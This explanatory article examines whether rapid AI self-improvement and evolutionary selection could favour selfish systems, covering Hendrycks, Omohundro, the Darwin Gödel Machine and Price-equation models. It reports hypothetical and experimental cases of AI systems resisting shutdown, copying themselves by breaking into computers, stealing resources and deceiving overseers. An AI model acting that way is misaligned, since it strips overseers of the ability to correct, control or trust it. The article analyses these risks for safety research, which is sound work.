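# Rapid AI self-improvement and evolution as a route to more competitive, self-interested systems

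## The argument in five steps

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design or train better AI systems, which then do the same. People have speculated about it since the 1960s, mostly imagining that each machine would build a more intelligent one and humans would fall behind. A newer argument is based on evolution. If AI systems help to make their successors, and some successors spread more widely than others, the population of AI systems will change from one generation to the next, as a population of bacteria does. Several biologists and AI researchers think this change would favour systems whose behaviour increases their own spread at people's expense, and that it could happen very quickly.

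The best-known version is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, who in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) built it from two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Spelling out what those premises need, and adding speed, gives five steps:

1. AI systems do a growing share of the work of making their successors, so generations get shorter.
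2. Successors differ from one another, and each tends to resemble the system it came from.
3. Some spread more than others, because people or machines copy, run or imitate them more.
4. The traits that spread include selfish behaviour.
5. All this happens faster than people can notice and correct it.

If step 4 doesn't hold, AI systems change quickly but may still be perfectly useful. If step 5 doesn't hold, people can deal with problems as they come up. Most of the dispute is about these two steps and about who does the copying in step 3. The main critics hold that people still choose which AI systems to copy.

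An agent is an AI model set up to take actions over many steps, together with its instructions, tools and memory. One example in *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (2026) is OpenClaw, a popular platform that connects a language model to lasting memory, tools and a control loop that determines when the agent acts. A changed successor can therefore be the same model with instructions rewritten by a person or by the agent itself.

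A generation is one round of making changed successors and choosing which of them to keep or copy. It may take a year or a second. Fitness means how widely a system spreads compared with others, regardless of how good it is, so a spam program with a million running copies is fitter than an excellent medical model that its makers have shelved.

### What it takes for a population to evolve

The argument can borrow from biology because the conditions for natural selection are so general. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's reasoning to three principles that people still use. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance, which Hendrycks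 calls retention). Lewontin wrote that the population will change while all three hold.

Lewontin pointed out that the principles of natural selection require a correlation between parent and offspring but don't specify what produces it, so cultural inheritance would satisfy them just as genes do. They don't require a struggle over scarce resources either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still become a larger share of the population.

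One of Lewontin's examples comes fairly close to software. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants. When a chemical that interferes with copying was present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Nothing in the mixture was alive or wanted anything, and which molecule was fitter depended on what else was present.

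Hendrycks argues that AI systems will easily meet the three conditions. They will vary because companies, armies and private users want different things and will adapt their agents accordingly. They will inherit traits because developers build new systems by modifying old ones, and even when training a model from scratch, they reuse designs, datasets and training environments that worked before. Their fitness will differ because some products win more users and competitors imitate them. This pattern has already appeared in web browsers. Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft later built a browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

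In the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reads Lewontin's summary as a conditional statement that a population will evolve if the principles hold. The principles are easy to satisfy, and satisfying them doesn't imply that a population will evolve in any particular direction, so the claim that selfishness will evolve needs a separate argument.

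The conditions have exceptions as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations that meet all of them but stay the same because selection keeps several variants in balance. It also gives Godfrey-Smith's example of variants that leave the same average number of offspring but differ in generation time. The population evolves anyway because one variant reproduces twice as fast. Similarly, a kind of AI system that people can revise and redeploy quickly might crowd out a slower kind without being better at anything else.

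Inheritance is the condition most open to doubt. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who has modeled the process mathematically, writes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) that advanced AI systems may design descendants that have little in common with their parents after a single generation. Hendrycks holds that each version need only resemble the one just before it, and that big changes over a year would reflect many small steps taken quickly. That argument works for a long series of modest revisions, but much less well if a single revision changes nearly everything, because the successor may then lack a trait that helped its parent spread.

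### Selfish behaviour without selfish intent

In this argument, behaviour is "selfish" if it increases a system's own spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Hendrycks explains the usage with lions. Males often kill cubs fathered by other males, after which the mother is ready to mate again sooner. A male that cared for every cub would leave fewer of his own, so a gene for such kindness would not last long.

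Manipulation does not require intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects, though it has no mind. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of work by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, gives this example. If the comparison holds, AI systems could become harmful in this way well before they match humans at every task.

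The definition is very broad, however. Hendrycks applies it to an AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job, calling this "often selfish behavior without any intent". By that standard, a bookkeeping program that sells well is selfish, and so is an agent that lies to its overseers to avoid being switched off. Hardly anyone doubts that the bookkeeping program will spread. The alarming predictions are about deceptive agents. Hendrycks expects competition to reward them because an agent with weaker scruples has more options. Evidence that AI displaces workers does very little to support those predictions.

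### From Good to evolvable AI

The oldest part of the argument concerns speed. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded, in a passage quoted on organism.earth, that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more probable than not that this machine would arrive within the twentieth century, but it did not. Good described a series of designers, each better than the one before, with no population of machines and no competition among them.

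As Lo and Zhao (2026) recount in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Farmer and Belin had already argued in a 1991 essay that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. Evolution would then run far faster than in biology, because artificial organisms could pass on directly what they had learned and new features would come from design instead of chance.

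The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached a worrying conclusion by another route in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These drives include self-protection, gaining resources and keeping goals unchanged. This reasoning is part of what people now call instrumental convergence. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so capable goal-directed systems would tend to pursue both.

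Hendrycks's 2023 paper shifted the focus from a single machine's goals to the environment in which many machines compete. Companies and armed forces want the most effective agents they can get, copy what works for their rivals, and hand over more decisions as checking comes to seem like a waste of time. On this account, a developer who builds a well-behaved system doesn't solve the problem, because someone else will build a less scrupulous one that will outcompete it.

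The argument appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, in *Evolvable AI* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They describe two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves and compete without people choosing among them. Their top recommendation is complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

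Their best-known critic is the philosopher Maarten Boudry. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he agrees that the debate needs more evolutionary thinking but argues that they overstate how close the danger is.

### Generations and clock time

Biological evolution is slow because most familiar organisms take months or years to reproduce. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, not the time that passes. If one variant gains 1% on its rival every generation, the ratio between them grows tenfold in about 231 generations. That takes more than two centuries at one generation a year, but about 14 minutes at a thousand generations an hour.

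Hendrycks imagines AI systems that copy their code and edit it like any other program, with modifications "speeding up to hundreds or thousands of times per hour". Millions or billions of generations could then pass within a human lifetime. The arithmetic is right (a thousand an hour for eighty years comes to about 700 million), but the rate comes from a scenario that Hendrycks labels hypothetical and far from certain, not from a measurement.

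A generation also includes selection, so making modified copies quickly is not enough to make generations pass quickly. A program can produce a thousand edited copies of itself in an hour, but if somebody has to run each copy for a day to learn whether it is any good, testing limits the speed of evolution, and the thousand copies are one highly varied generation. For selection to run as fast as Hendrycks imagines, the copies must also be evaluated that fast, probably by machines.

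### Fast, evolving, selfish

AI could improve quickly, evolve, or become selfish without doing the other two, but writers on this subject often treat these three predictions as a single claim.

Fast improvement doesn't require evolution. A single system that keeps rewriting itself, with no rivals or copies, has no population for selection to act on. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022), an essay from a biologist's point of view, remarks that recursive self-improvement could cause problems but "is not replication". Harris expects a form of evolution to emerge as self-improvement becomes widespread, but its cause is that some systems get more computing power for their descendants than others do. Speed also doesn't determine the direction of change. In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent that judges its variants by a faulty standard reaches the wrong behaviour sooner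 when it tries more variants.

Evolution can be slow and harmless. Browsers took decades to develop from the first simple programs into Chrome, largely by becoming more useful. Farm animals have been under selection for thousands of years, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that breeding has made them easier to control. In Harris's model, even fitness does not necessarily rise over time without further assumptions.

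Selfishness could appear in a machine with no evolutionary history. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so if it were sufficiently capable, it would resist being unplugged. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Omohundro derives all of this behavior from the goal, without assuming any rival robots.

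An agent that dodges a shutdown or copies itself without permission is behaving selfishly in the sense used here, but the cause might be its goal or its training rather than selection. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, some by breaking into other computers, and they grant that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". Showing selection would require evidence that such agents spread more than others because of this behavior, and that their successors behaved the same way.

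## How AI systems produce changed successors

How much a successor resembles its parent depends on which parts change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts that can change: the underlying model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools, and its architecture, which determines what runs when. An agent that adds a line to its own notes changes its context but not its model. A company that trains a new model may replace nearly everything.

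People and AI systems now make successors in five ways: by editing the text and tools around a model, having an agent rewrite its own code, training a model further on its own output, using AI to build the next model, and copying from other systems.

### Rewriting instructions, tools and memory

The easiest way to produce a changed successor is to keep the same model and change the text around it. The agent, or another model, reads a record of earlier attempts and changes the instructions, notes or tools. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as Reflexion, which stores an agent's written criticism of its own attempts, and Voyager, which writes small programs for new skills and keeps them in a library. Anyone who saved the old files can undo such a change exactly.

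Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, evolves a population of instructions for a task, such as solving school mathematics problems. It picks two instructions at random and scores them on a batch of questions. A language model then rewrites the better one, and the rewritten copy replaces the worse one. Each instruction also carries a second instruction for how to do the rewriting. Promptbreeder mutates that too, so the method of producing variants also evolves. People choose the questions, so they decide what counts as better.

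Changes of this kind can be very quick. Live-SWE-Agent, one of the systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), alters its own tools while working on a software problem. But a quick change isn't always a new generation. If an agent adds every conversation to its notes, there is no selection between versions, so Lin and colleagues exclude such agents from their definition of self-evolving systems. If the agent keeps the notes that helped and deletes the rest, there is selection, but among notes rather than whole agents.

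AI systems can change with little human involvement. Lin and colleagues define a self-evolving agent as one that decides when and what to change, within any limits its designers set, without needing human approval for each step.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

An agent's code determines which tools the model can use, what it sees after each action, and what happens when an attempt fails. An agent that programs well enough can edit that code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical program called the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove that about a realistic AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a rewrite helps.

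The system starts with an archive containing a single coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. This agent solved 20% of the tasks it was tested on from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects.

The program then picks a parent from the archive by weighted lottery. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its weight is

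1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a selection weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves 20% gets about 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, so the two are about equally likely to be the next parent. Better agents have more children, but weaker ones always have some chance of being selected.

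Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer. The parent makes this change to its own code, and the result is the child. Since o1 also sees the hidden tests for the failed task, it could in principle suggest writing the answers into the code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this.

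Each child first attempts ten tasks to show that it still works. If it does, it attempts fifty more. A child that then scores above 40% and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140. Any child that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Only 51% of the children could, and the program discarded the rest.

After the system had produced 80 children, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ones a human programmer might suggest. The original editing tool could only overwrite a whole file, but later agents could replace a single passage. Later agents also retried if an attempt had changed only the test files, and they made several attempts and had a model pick the best.

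The SWE-bench run produced eighty children in about two weeks and cost about $22,000. That is about one child every four hours, and since two were in progress at a time, each took roughly eight hours from the choice of a parent to the end of testing. The thousand generations an hour that Hendrycks imagines would be about 8,000 times faster. Running one agent through sixty tasks cost about $350, so most of the money probably went on testing the children. The best agent's line of descent has fewer than eighty generations because the archive branches.

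Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. With no archive and each child replacing its parent, the best score was 23%. Always choosing the top scorer as parent gave 39.7%. They conclude that poor agents are useful as ancestors of better ones, and the winner's ancestry includes two agents that scored below their own parents. But the archive may matter less than this suggests. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists SICA, a similar system without such an archive, which went from 17% to 53% on fifty SWE-bench problems in only 15 rounds.

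The most informative comparison is with a version in which the original agent made every modification, so the modifier never improved. That version still reached 39%. Ordinary search with a fixed modifier therefore accounts for 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain, and improvement in the modifier accounts for at most 11. Even those 11 are uncertain, because the full system cost more than twice as much to run.

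The language models, the benchmarks, and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents stayed fixed throughout, and no agent could change them. Müller and colleagues nevertheless describe such techniques as "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry quotes them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and objects that success on benchmarks chosen by people largely determines which agents reproduce. Boudry is right about this experiment, though people set only the criterion and did not decide individually which agents reproduced.

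Later systems score higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by their descendants' performance as well as their own, because an agent that programs well doesn't necessarily produce good successors. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that it reached 56.7% on a set of sixty SWE-bench tasks, and that a system published by Liu and colleagues in 2026 reached 78.3% on a sixty-task set and 93.3% on Polyglot. These systems use different language models from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better evolution and how much from a better model.

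Other researchers have built systems in which some of the parts that Zhang and colleagues kept fixed can change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents as able to edit the procedure for making modifications. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, one of the systems in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a reviewer agent that supplies part of the evaluation evolves together with the coding agent.

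*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes AIDE², an AI research agent that rewrites its own code, tries the new versions on research tasks and keeps those that do best on hidden evaluations. The best version it found matched or beat a leading research agent built by human engineers. The whole process took eight days, according to *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

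### Training a model on its own output

Further training changes the model itself. In self-rewarding training, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues describe, a model writes several answers to a question and scores them, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The successor starts with its parent's weights, and training slightly changes many of them. Lin and colleagues call such changes irreversible. Developers can go back to a saved copy, but they can't easily undo one change and keep everything the model learned afterwards.

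Some systems automate more of the training process than producing answers. *RSI-Anything* (2026) mentions one that trains a model together with its practice environment and the reward model that scores it. Another keeps learning from users after deployment. People still choose the starting model and the method, and can stop the process, but they don't see most of the individual training examples.

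When an AI system learns from text generated by its parent, some of what the parent could produce is lost. Giorgio Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, models this loss in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) by treating each round of training as a generation in population genetics. In the simplest version of the model, a child learns only from n samples of its parent's output. Diversity, the chance that two random samples differ, is then multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation. With 200 samples, half of it is gone after about 138 generations. Rare abilities disappear first, because a child can't learn what never appeared in its sample. Biologists call this genetic drift, and it happens even without selection.

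Real networks can lose variety much faster. When Gilestro repeatedly trained an image generator on its own output, it went from thirty distinct kinds of image to one within fifteen generations, while mixing in about 10% real data preserved all thirty. In the simple model, diversity depends on the number of real samples, not their share. Ten real samples per generation keep 95% of the original overall diversity, however much generated text is added, but a particular rare ability can still vanish. If it appears in one of every ten thousand real examples, each generation's training data needs about ten thousand real examples to have a decent chance of including it.

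Successors can lose rare behaviours by chance, which counts both against and for the evolutionary argument. If one model in a lineage acquired a rare habit that helped it spread, its successors could lose that habit unless selection or fresh data maintained it. They could lose a rarely used safety behaviour in the same way.

### AI systems that work on the next model

A company builds a new model from its code, its data and the results of earlier experiments, and AI systems now contribute to all three. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase as of May 2026, and that engineers increasingly set the goal and left the method to the model.

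A successor may share none of its predecessor's weights, but it inherits designs, datasets, training code and tests, and sometimes text that the older model wrote. A model that only writes code for its successor, such as a bug fix in the data-loading software, passes on little of its own behaviour, but one that writes or grades training examples may pass on a good deal. Gilestro reports that in documented cases over 98% of the data for leading models' alignment training, the stage that shapes how they behave, is synthetic.

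Each new generation of a model takes months to produce. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet four months after the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. Training also needs so much computing power that managers have to approve it, and they decide again whether to release the model. Zhang and colleagues say they did not let their agents retrain the underlying model because of the computing power required.

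Training new models is slow, and it limits how much agents can gain from quicker kinds of self-revision. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes that self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. A new model is an obvious way to enlarge it. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their best evolved agent, the agent's SWE-bench score rose from 50% to 59.5% without further evolution. The same model scored only 19% in the original, unevolved agent, so the result needed both the better code and the better model. On Polyglot, however, the evolved code did little for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it hadn't evolved with, raising its score from 35.6% to 36.8%.

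### Copying from other lineages

A successor can also take traits from systems that aren't its ancestors. In distillation, developers train a model on another model's outputs. They need only the outputs, so they can imitate a competitor's model even if its weights are secret. In merging, developers combine the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. The models have to be built alike, but merging can take minutes because it needs no new training. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, held more than three million models by 2026, and according to Gilestro most were fine-tuned, distilled or merged versions of a few originals.

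Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains that Müller and colleagues compare this with gene transfer between bacteria. Bacteria can pick up genes from neighbours that aren't their parents, sometimes even from other species. Antibiotic resistance can spread this way without each kind of bacterium evolving it separately.

Whether a successor keeps its parents' useful traits depends on how those traits are combined. In the 1860s the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that if offspring were an average of their parents, a useful new trait would be halved at every cross. After ten crosses with ordinary partners, less than a thousandth of it would be left. Genes avoid this dilution because each is passed on whole or not at all. Gilestro finds that both kinds of inheritance are possible in AI systems. If developers train a child system on a blend of its parents' outputs, it gains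 nothing from having more than one parent. If they merge the parents in a way that carries over the best of each one intact, the advantage survives. In repeated runs, language models merged from specialists outperformed all their parents.

Some merges fail outright. Gilestro's experiments suggest that this happens when two lineages have learned conflicting conventions, and that drifting apart is not enough to cause it. Biologists would regard this kind of incompatibility as the beginning of separate species.

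The choice of which systems to combine is already partly automatic. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, the company Sakana AI describes using evolution to find good recipes for merging existing models. Its longer-term aim is an ecosystem of specialised models that compete and combine their skills. Agents that rewrite their code can also borrow from each other. Group-Evolving Agents, another of the systems in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, makes new agents by crossing different branches of the family tree.

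### How this differs from mutation

A coding agent's log shows where it failed, and the next change addresses that failure. Mutations in living things, by contrast, are random with respect to what the organism needs. A mutation that protects bacteria from an antibiotic arises by chance, not because the bacteria need it. AI agents also pass on acquired traits. A copy of an agent starts with everything in the original's memory, whereas a blacksmith's children aren't born with strong arms. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research lists both differences among the reasons AI could evolve faster than organisms.

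Directed changes need fewer attempts than random edits, which would break a working program nearly every time. Eighty randomly edited children would yield no improvement. Lo and Zhao add that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare, whereas learning lets every lineage move towards it. Directed changes can still fail. Almost half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could no longer edit code properly, although a capable model had planned each change and another had carried it out.

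A single change can also be very large, which can make a successor less like its predecessor. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each child stays close to its parent because it is the parent's code plus one feature. A newly trained model resembles its predecessor only if its developers reused the same data and methods or trained it on the predecessor's output. Harris's doubt about inheritance therefore applies mainly to new models and hardly at all to agents that edit their own files. The successors that arrive fastest are also the most like their parents, which fits the evolutionary argument, but their underlying model doesn't change.

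Transfer between lineages also speeds up evolution. If two useful changes appear in different lineages that never mix, one has to appear a second time before any system can have both. Merging or copying combines them immediately. It also makes a system's traits harder to predict from its parent's, since any given trait may have come from elsewhere.

A copied piece, such as a tool or a set of instructions, can pass from system to system unchanged. Selection could then favour a piece because it gets copied a lot, whether or not the agents that carry it do well. Lin and colleagues warn of a similar risk within a single lineage, where a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the library for all later generations.

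The table compares the five ways. The time for code rewriting comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the other times are rough estimates that include some testing.

| How the successor is made | Length of a generation | Size of the change | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting instructions, tools or memory | Minutes to hours | Usually small, such as a note or one tool | The limits, and often nothing about individual edits |
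| Rewriting the agent's own code | About eight hours | One feature, or occasionally a new way of working | The tests, the underlying model and usually the rules for choosing parents |
| Training on the model's own output | Hours to weeks | Small shifts in many weights, which add up | The starting model, the method and when to stop |
| AI work on the next model | Months | Up to nearly everything | The goals, the training run and the release |
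| Copying from other lineages | Minutes to hours for merging, days to weeks for imitation | From one skill to a mixture of whole models | Which systems to copy, unless an automated search picks them |

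## The mathematics of selection among AI systems

How far a trait spreads depends on how many successors its carriers leave and how faithfully those successors keep it. Biologists have had equations for this since the early twentieth century, but Hendrycks made the case about AI in words. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post on Hendrycks's paper, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why anyone would leap to such extreme conclusions without building a model. He wanted any model to account for people copying and recommending AI systems that please them, and for their ability to use principal-agent contracts, which reward someone for acting in another's interest. Several models have appeared since, and the basic ones need only arithmetic.

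### Selection and correction

Suppose that 50 of 100 AI systems deceive their users and that this helps them spread. Each deceiver leaves 1.2 successors on average, and each honest system leaves 1.0. The next generation has 60 deceivers and 50 honest systems, so the deceivers' share rises from 50% to 54.5%. Now suppose developers train 10% of those 60 deceivers to be honest. That leaves 54 deceivers among the 110 systems, or 49.1%, slightly below the original share.

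The Price equation, named after George Price, separates these two effects for any trait in any population:

W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of the trait a system has, w is its fitness (the number of successors it leaves), W is the average fitness, and ΔZ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the part due to selection. It is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors, and E means the average over all systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this part transmission bias.

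In the example, z is 1 for a deceiver and 0 for an honest system, so the average of z is the deceivers' share. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, and dividing by the average fitness of 1.1 gives a rise of 4.5 percentage points. The correction term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and dividing by 1.1 again gives a fall of 5.5 points.

The two terms cancel at a particular rate of correction. Let p be the deceivers' share, let each deceiver leave 1 + s successors for every one that an honest system leaves, and let developers correct a fraction c of the copied deceivers. The new share is

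p(1 + s)(1 − c) / (1 + ps).

This equals the old share when (1 + s)(1 − c) = 1 + ps, so the break-even rate is

c = s(1 − p) / (1 + s).

When deceivers have a 20% advantage and make up half the population, developers have to correct 8.3% of the copied deceivers to stop their share from growing, which is why correcting 10% was enough. The threshold rises to 16.5% if only 1% of systems deceive and falls to 1.7% if 90% do. It is higher when deceivers are rare because they then have an advantage over almost every other system. But developers have fewer systems to correct overall, about one in 500 at a 1% share compared with one in 22 at a 50% share.

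Because the break-even rate depends on the share of deceivers, correcting them at a constant rate doesn't necessarily eliminate the trait. If developers keep correcting 10% of copied deceivers, the share falls from 50% to 40% and stays there, since 10% is the break-even rate for a 40% share. If the share starts at 1%, it rises to the same 40%. Eliminating the trait takes a correction rate above s/(1 + s), which is 16.7% here. Repairing deceivers also works better than deleting them, because each repaired system adds to the honest population. If developers had deleted the six they caught, 54 of the remaining 104 systems would deceive, and the share would have risen to 51.9%. All of this assumes that developers can recognise a deceiver, which is the hard part.

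Training can also add a trait. If it accidentally makes one of the 50 honest successors deceptive, 55 of the 110 systems deceive and the share is back at exactly 50%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha counts cases like this as natural selection even though the population doesn't evolve, because selection is acting and transmission cancels its effect. So even if the rate of deception stayed the same through several generations of models, selection could still be favouring it.

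Okasha also points out that averages can mislead. Even if deceptive systems leave more successors on average than honest ones, and those successors usually resemble them, the share of deceptive systems might not rise. This happens if the deceptive systems with the most successors are also the ones whose successors stop deceiving. For example, users might heavily retrain a popular deceptive model but leave the few copies of an obscure one unchanged. For the same reason, correcting a widely copied system does more good than correcting one that hardly anyone uses.

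### From generations to time

The Price equation covers one generation and can't predict the next without further assumptions. If the advantage, s, stays the same and successors always keep the trait, the odds of the trait (the number of systems with it divided by the number without it) multiply by 1 + s every generation. A trait held by 1% of systems has odds of 1 to 99, so it reaches 50% when (1 + s) to the power of the number of generations equals 99. For a 10% advantage, that takes ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations, which is 48 years at one generation a year or two days at one an hour.

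| Fitness advantage | Generations from 1% to 50% | At one a year | At one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 462 years | 19 days |
| 10% | 48 | 48 years | 2 days |
| 50% | 11 | 11 years | 11 hours |
| 100% | 7 | 7 years | 7 hours |

Most of the visible change comes late. With a 10% advantage, the trait's share rises from 1% to only about 9% in the first 24 generations, then to about 50% in the next 24. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that the covariance in Price's equation is largest at intermediate shares and smallest when a trait is very rare or nearly universal. Anyone who waits for a clear trend before acting will therefore have used up much of the time available to act. Starting from one system in 10,000 instead of one in 100 only roughly doubles the time to reach 50%, from 48 generations to 97.

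The formula leaves out chance, which matters a great deal early on. Suppose a trait starts in a single system, and each carrier leaves a random number of successors, averaging 1.1 compared with 1.0 for other systems. The standard calculation gives the trait about an 18% chance of lasting. Otherwise, it disappears because its few carriers happen to leave no successors. The formula also assumes that nobody corrects systems that carry the trait. With a 10% advantage, correcting 5% of copied carriers each generation would keep the trait from ever exceeding 45% of systems.

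A trait can spread much faster, however, if systems acquire it deliberately. In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, conditions change and only one system in 10,000 already has the best behaviour for the new ones. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to cut the growth lost to wrong behaviour by 99%. If the other systems can learn, closing a tenth of the gap in each generation and passing on the improvement, it takes 22. If they also try out one variant of themselves per generation before learning, it takes 6.2. Lo and Zhao chose the learning rates for illustration, and every variant in their model moves in the right direction, which makes the last figure unrealistically low. Still, the comparison suggests that the odds formula best suits accidental traits, such as an unintended habit of deception. Whether real release schedules leave time for either kind of spread is discussed later.

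### Why fitness need not rise

Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, is what the Price equation becomes when the trait is fitness itself and successors are exact copies. Transmission bias is then zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance:

change in average fitness = variance in fitness / average fitness

A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. It stops rising once all systems are as fit as the fittest type in the original population. In the example with no correction, the variance is 0.01 and average fitness rises from 1.1 to 1.109. All of that increase comes from the deceivers' larger share, so average fitness may rise while the population becomes worse for its users.

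Exact copying is a poor assumption for systems that redesign themselves. In biology, a very fit type can lose if its offspring vary too much. Suppose one AI design leaves two successors per generation, 60% of which don't work, while another leaves one, which fails 10% of the time. The first averages 0.8 working successors and the second 0.9, so the second gradually takes over. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because a low, broad fitness peak, where most variants still work, can beat a tall, narrow one. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's successors were broken, so this robustness may matter for AI too.

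Harris's model allows for much bigger changes. It replaces small random mutations with a tree of programs, where each program branches to the successors it might design, each with some probability. Evolution only moves outward along the branches. The number of possible programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so evolving the same program twice is practically impossible, and there is no reason to expect the population to settle into a stable mixture as it can in biology.

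People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and that amount is the program's fitness in the Price equation. The equation also includes how successors differ from their parents. The AI systems determine this, not people, because a running program proposes whatever successors its code leads to.

A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to how its lineage will do. Harris introduces the lineage exponent, the long-run factor by which all of a program's descendants together multiply per generation. It is the geometric mean, over time, of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. The mean is geometric because growth compounds. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 has an ordinary average of 1.25, but it doubles and then halves, returning to its original size, so its exponent is 1. A lineage with a steady fitness of 1.1 will eventually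 outnumber it by an arbitrarily large factor.

In Harris's example, every program in a tree has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The first program has fitness 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. Their successors differ from them by 0.25, and the difference keeps halving with each generation, so fitness always stays between 0 and 2. Descendants of the 1.5 program can get arbitrarily close to 2, but descendants of the 0.5 program can never get past 1. These limits are the exponents of the two lineages. When the two programs appear, each has half the population. The fitter one's lineage has 75% after one generation and 90% after two. The same competition then repeats within that lineage, between programs with fitness 1.75 and 1.25, and so on. In the long run, only the line that took the fitter branch every time keeps its share.

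An exponent can fall from parent to successor but never rise, since anything a descendant achieves also counts for its ancestors. The first program in the example has fitness 1 and exponent 2. One of its grandchildren has a higher fitness, 1.25, but an exponent of only 1.5, because it cannot lead to the first program's best descendants. A developer who looked only at current performance would prefer the grandchild. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores parents partly by their descendants' performance, so it in effect roughly estimates the exponent.

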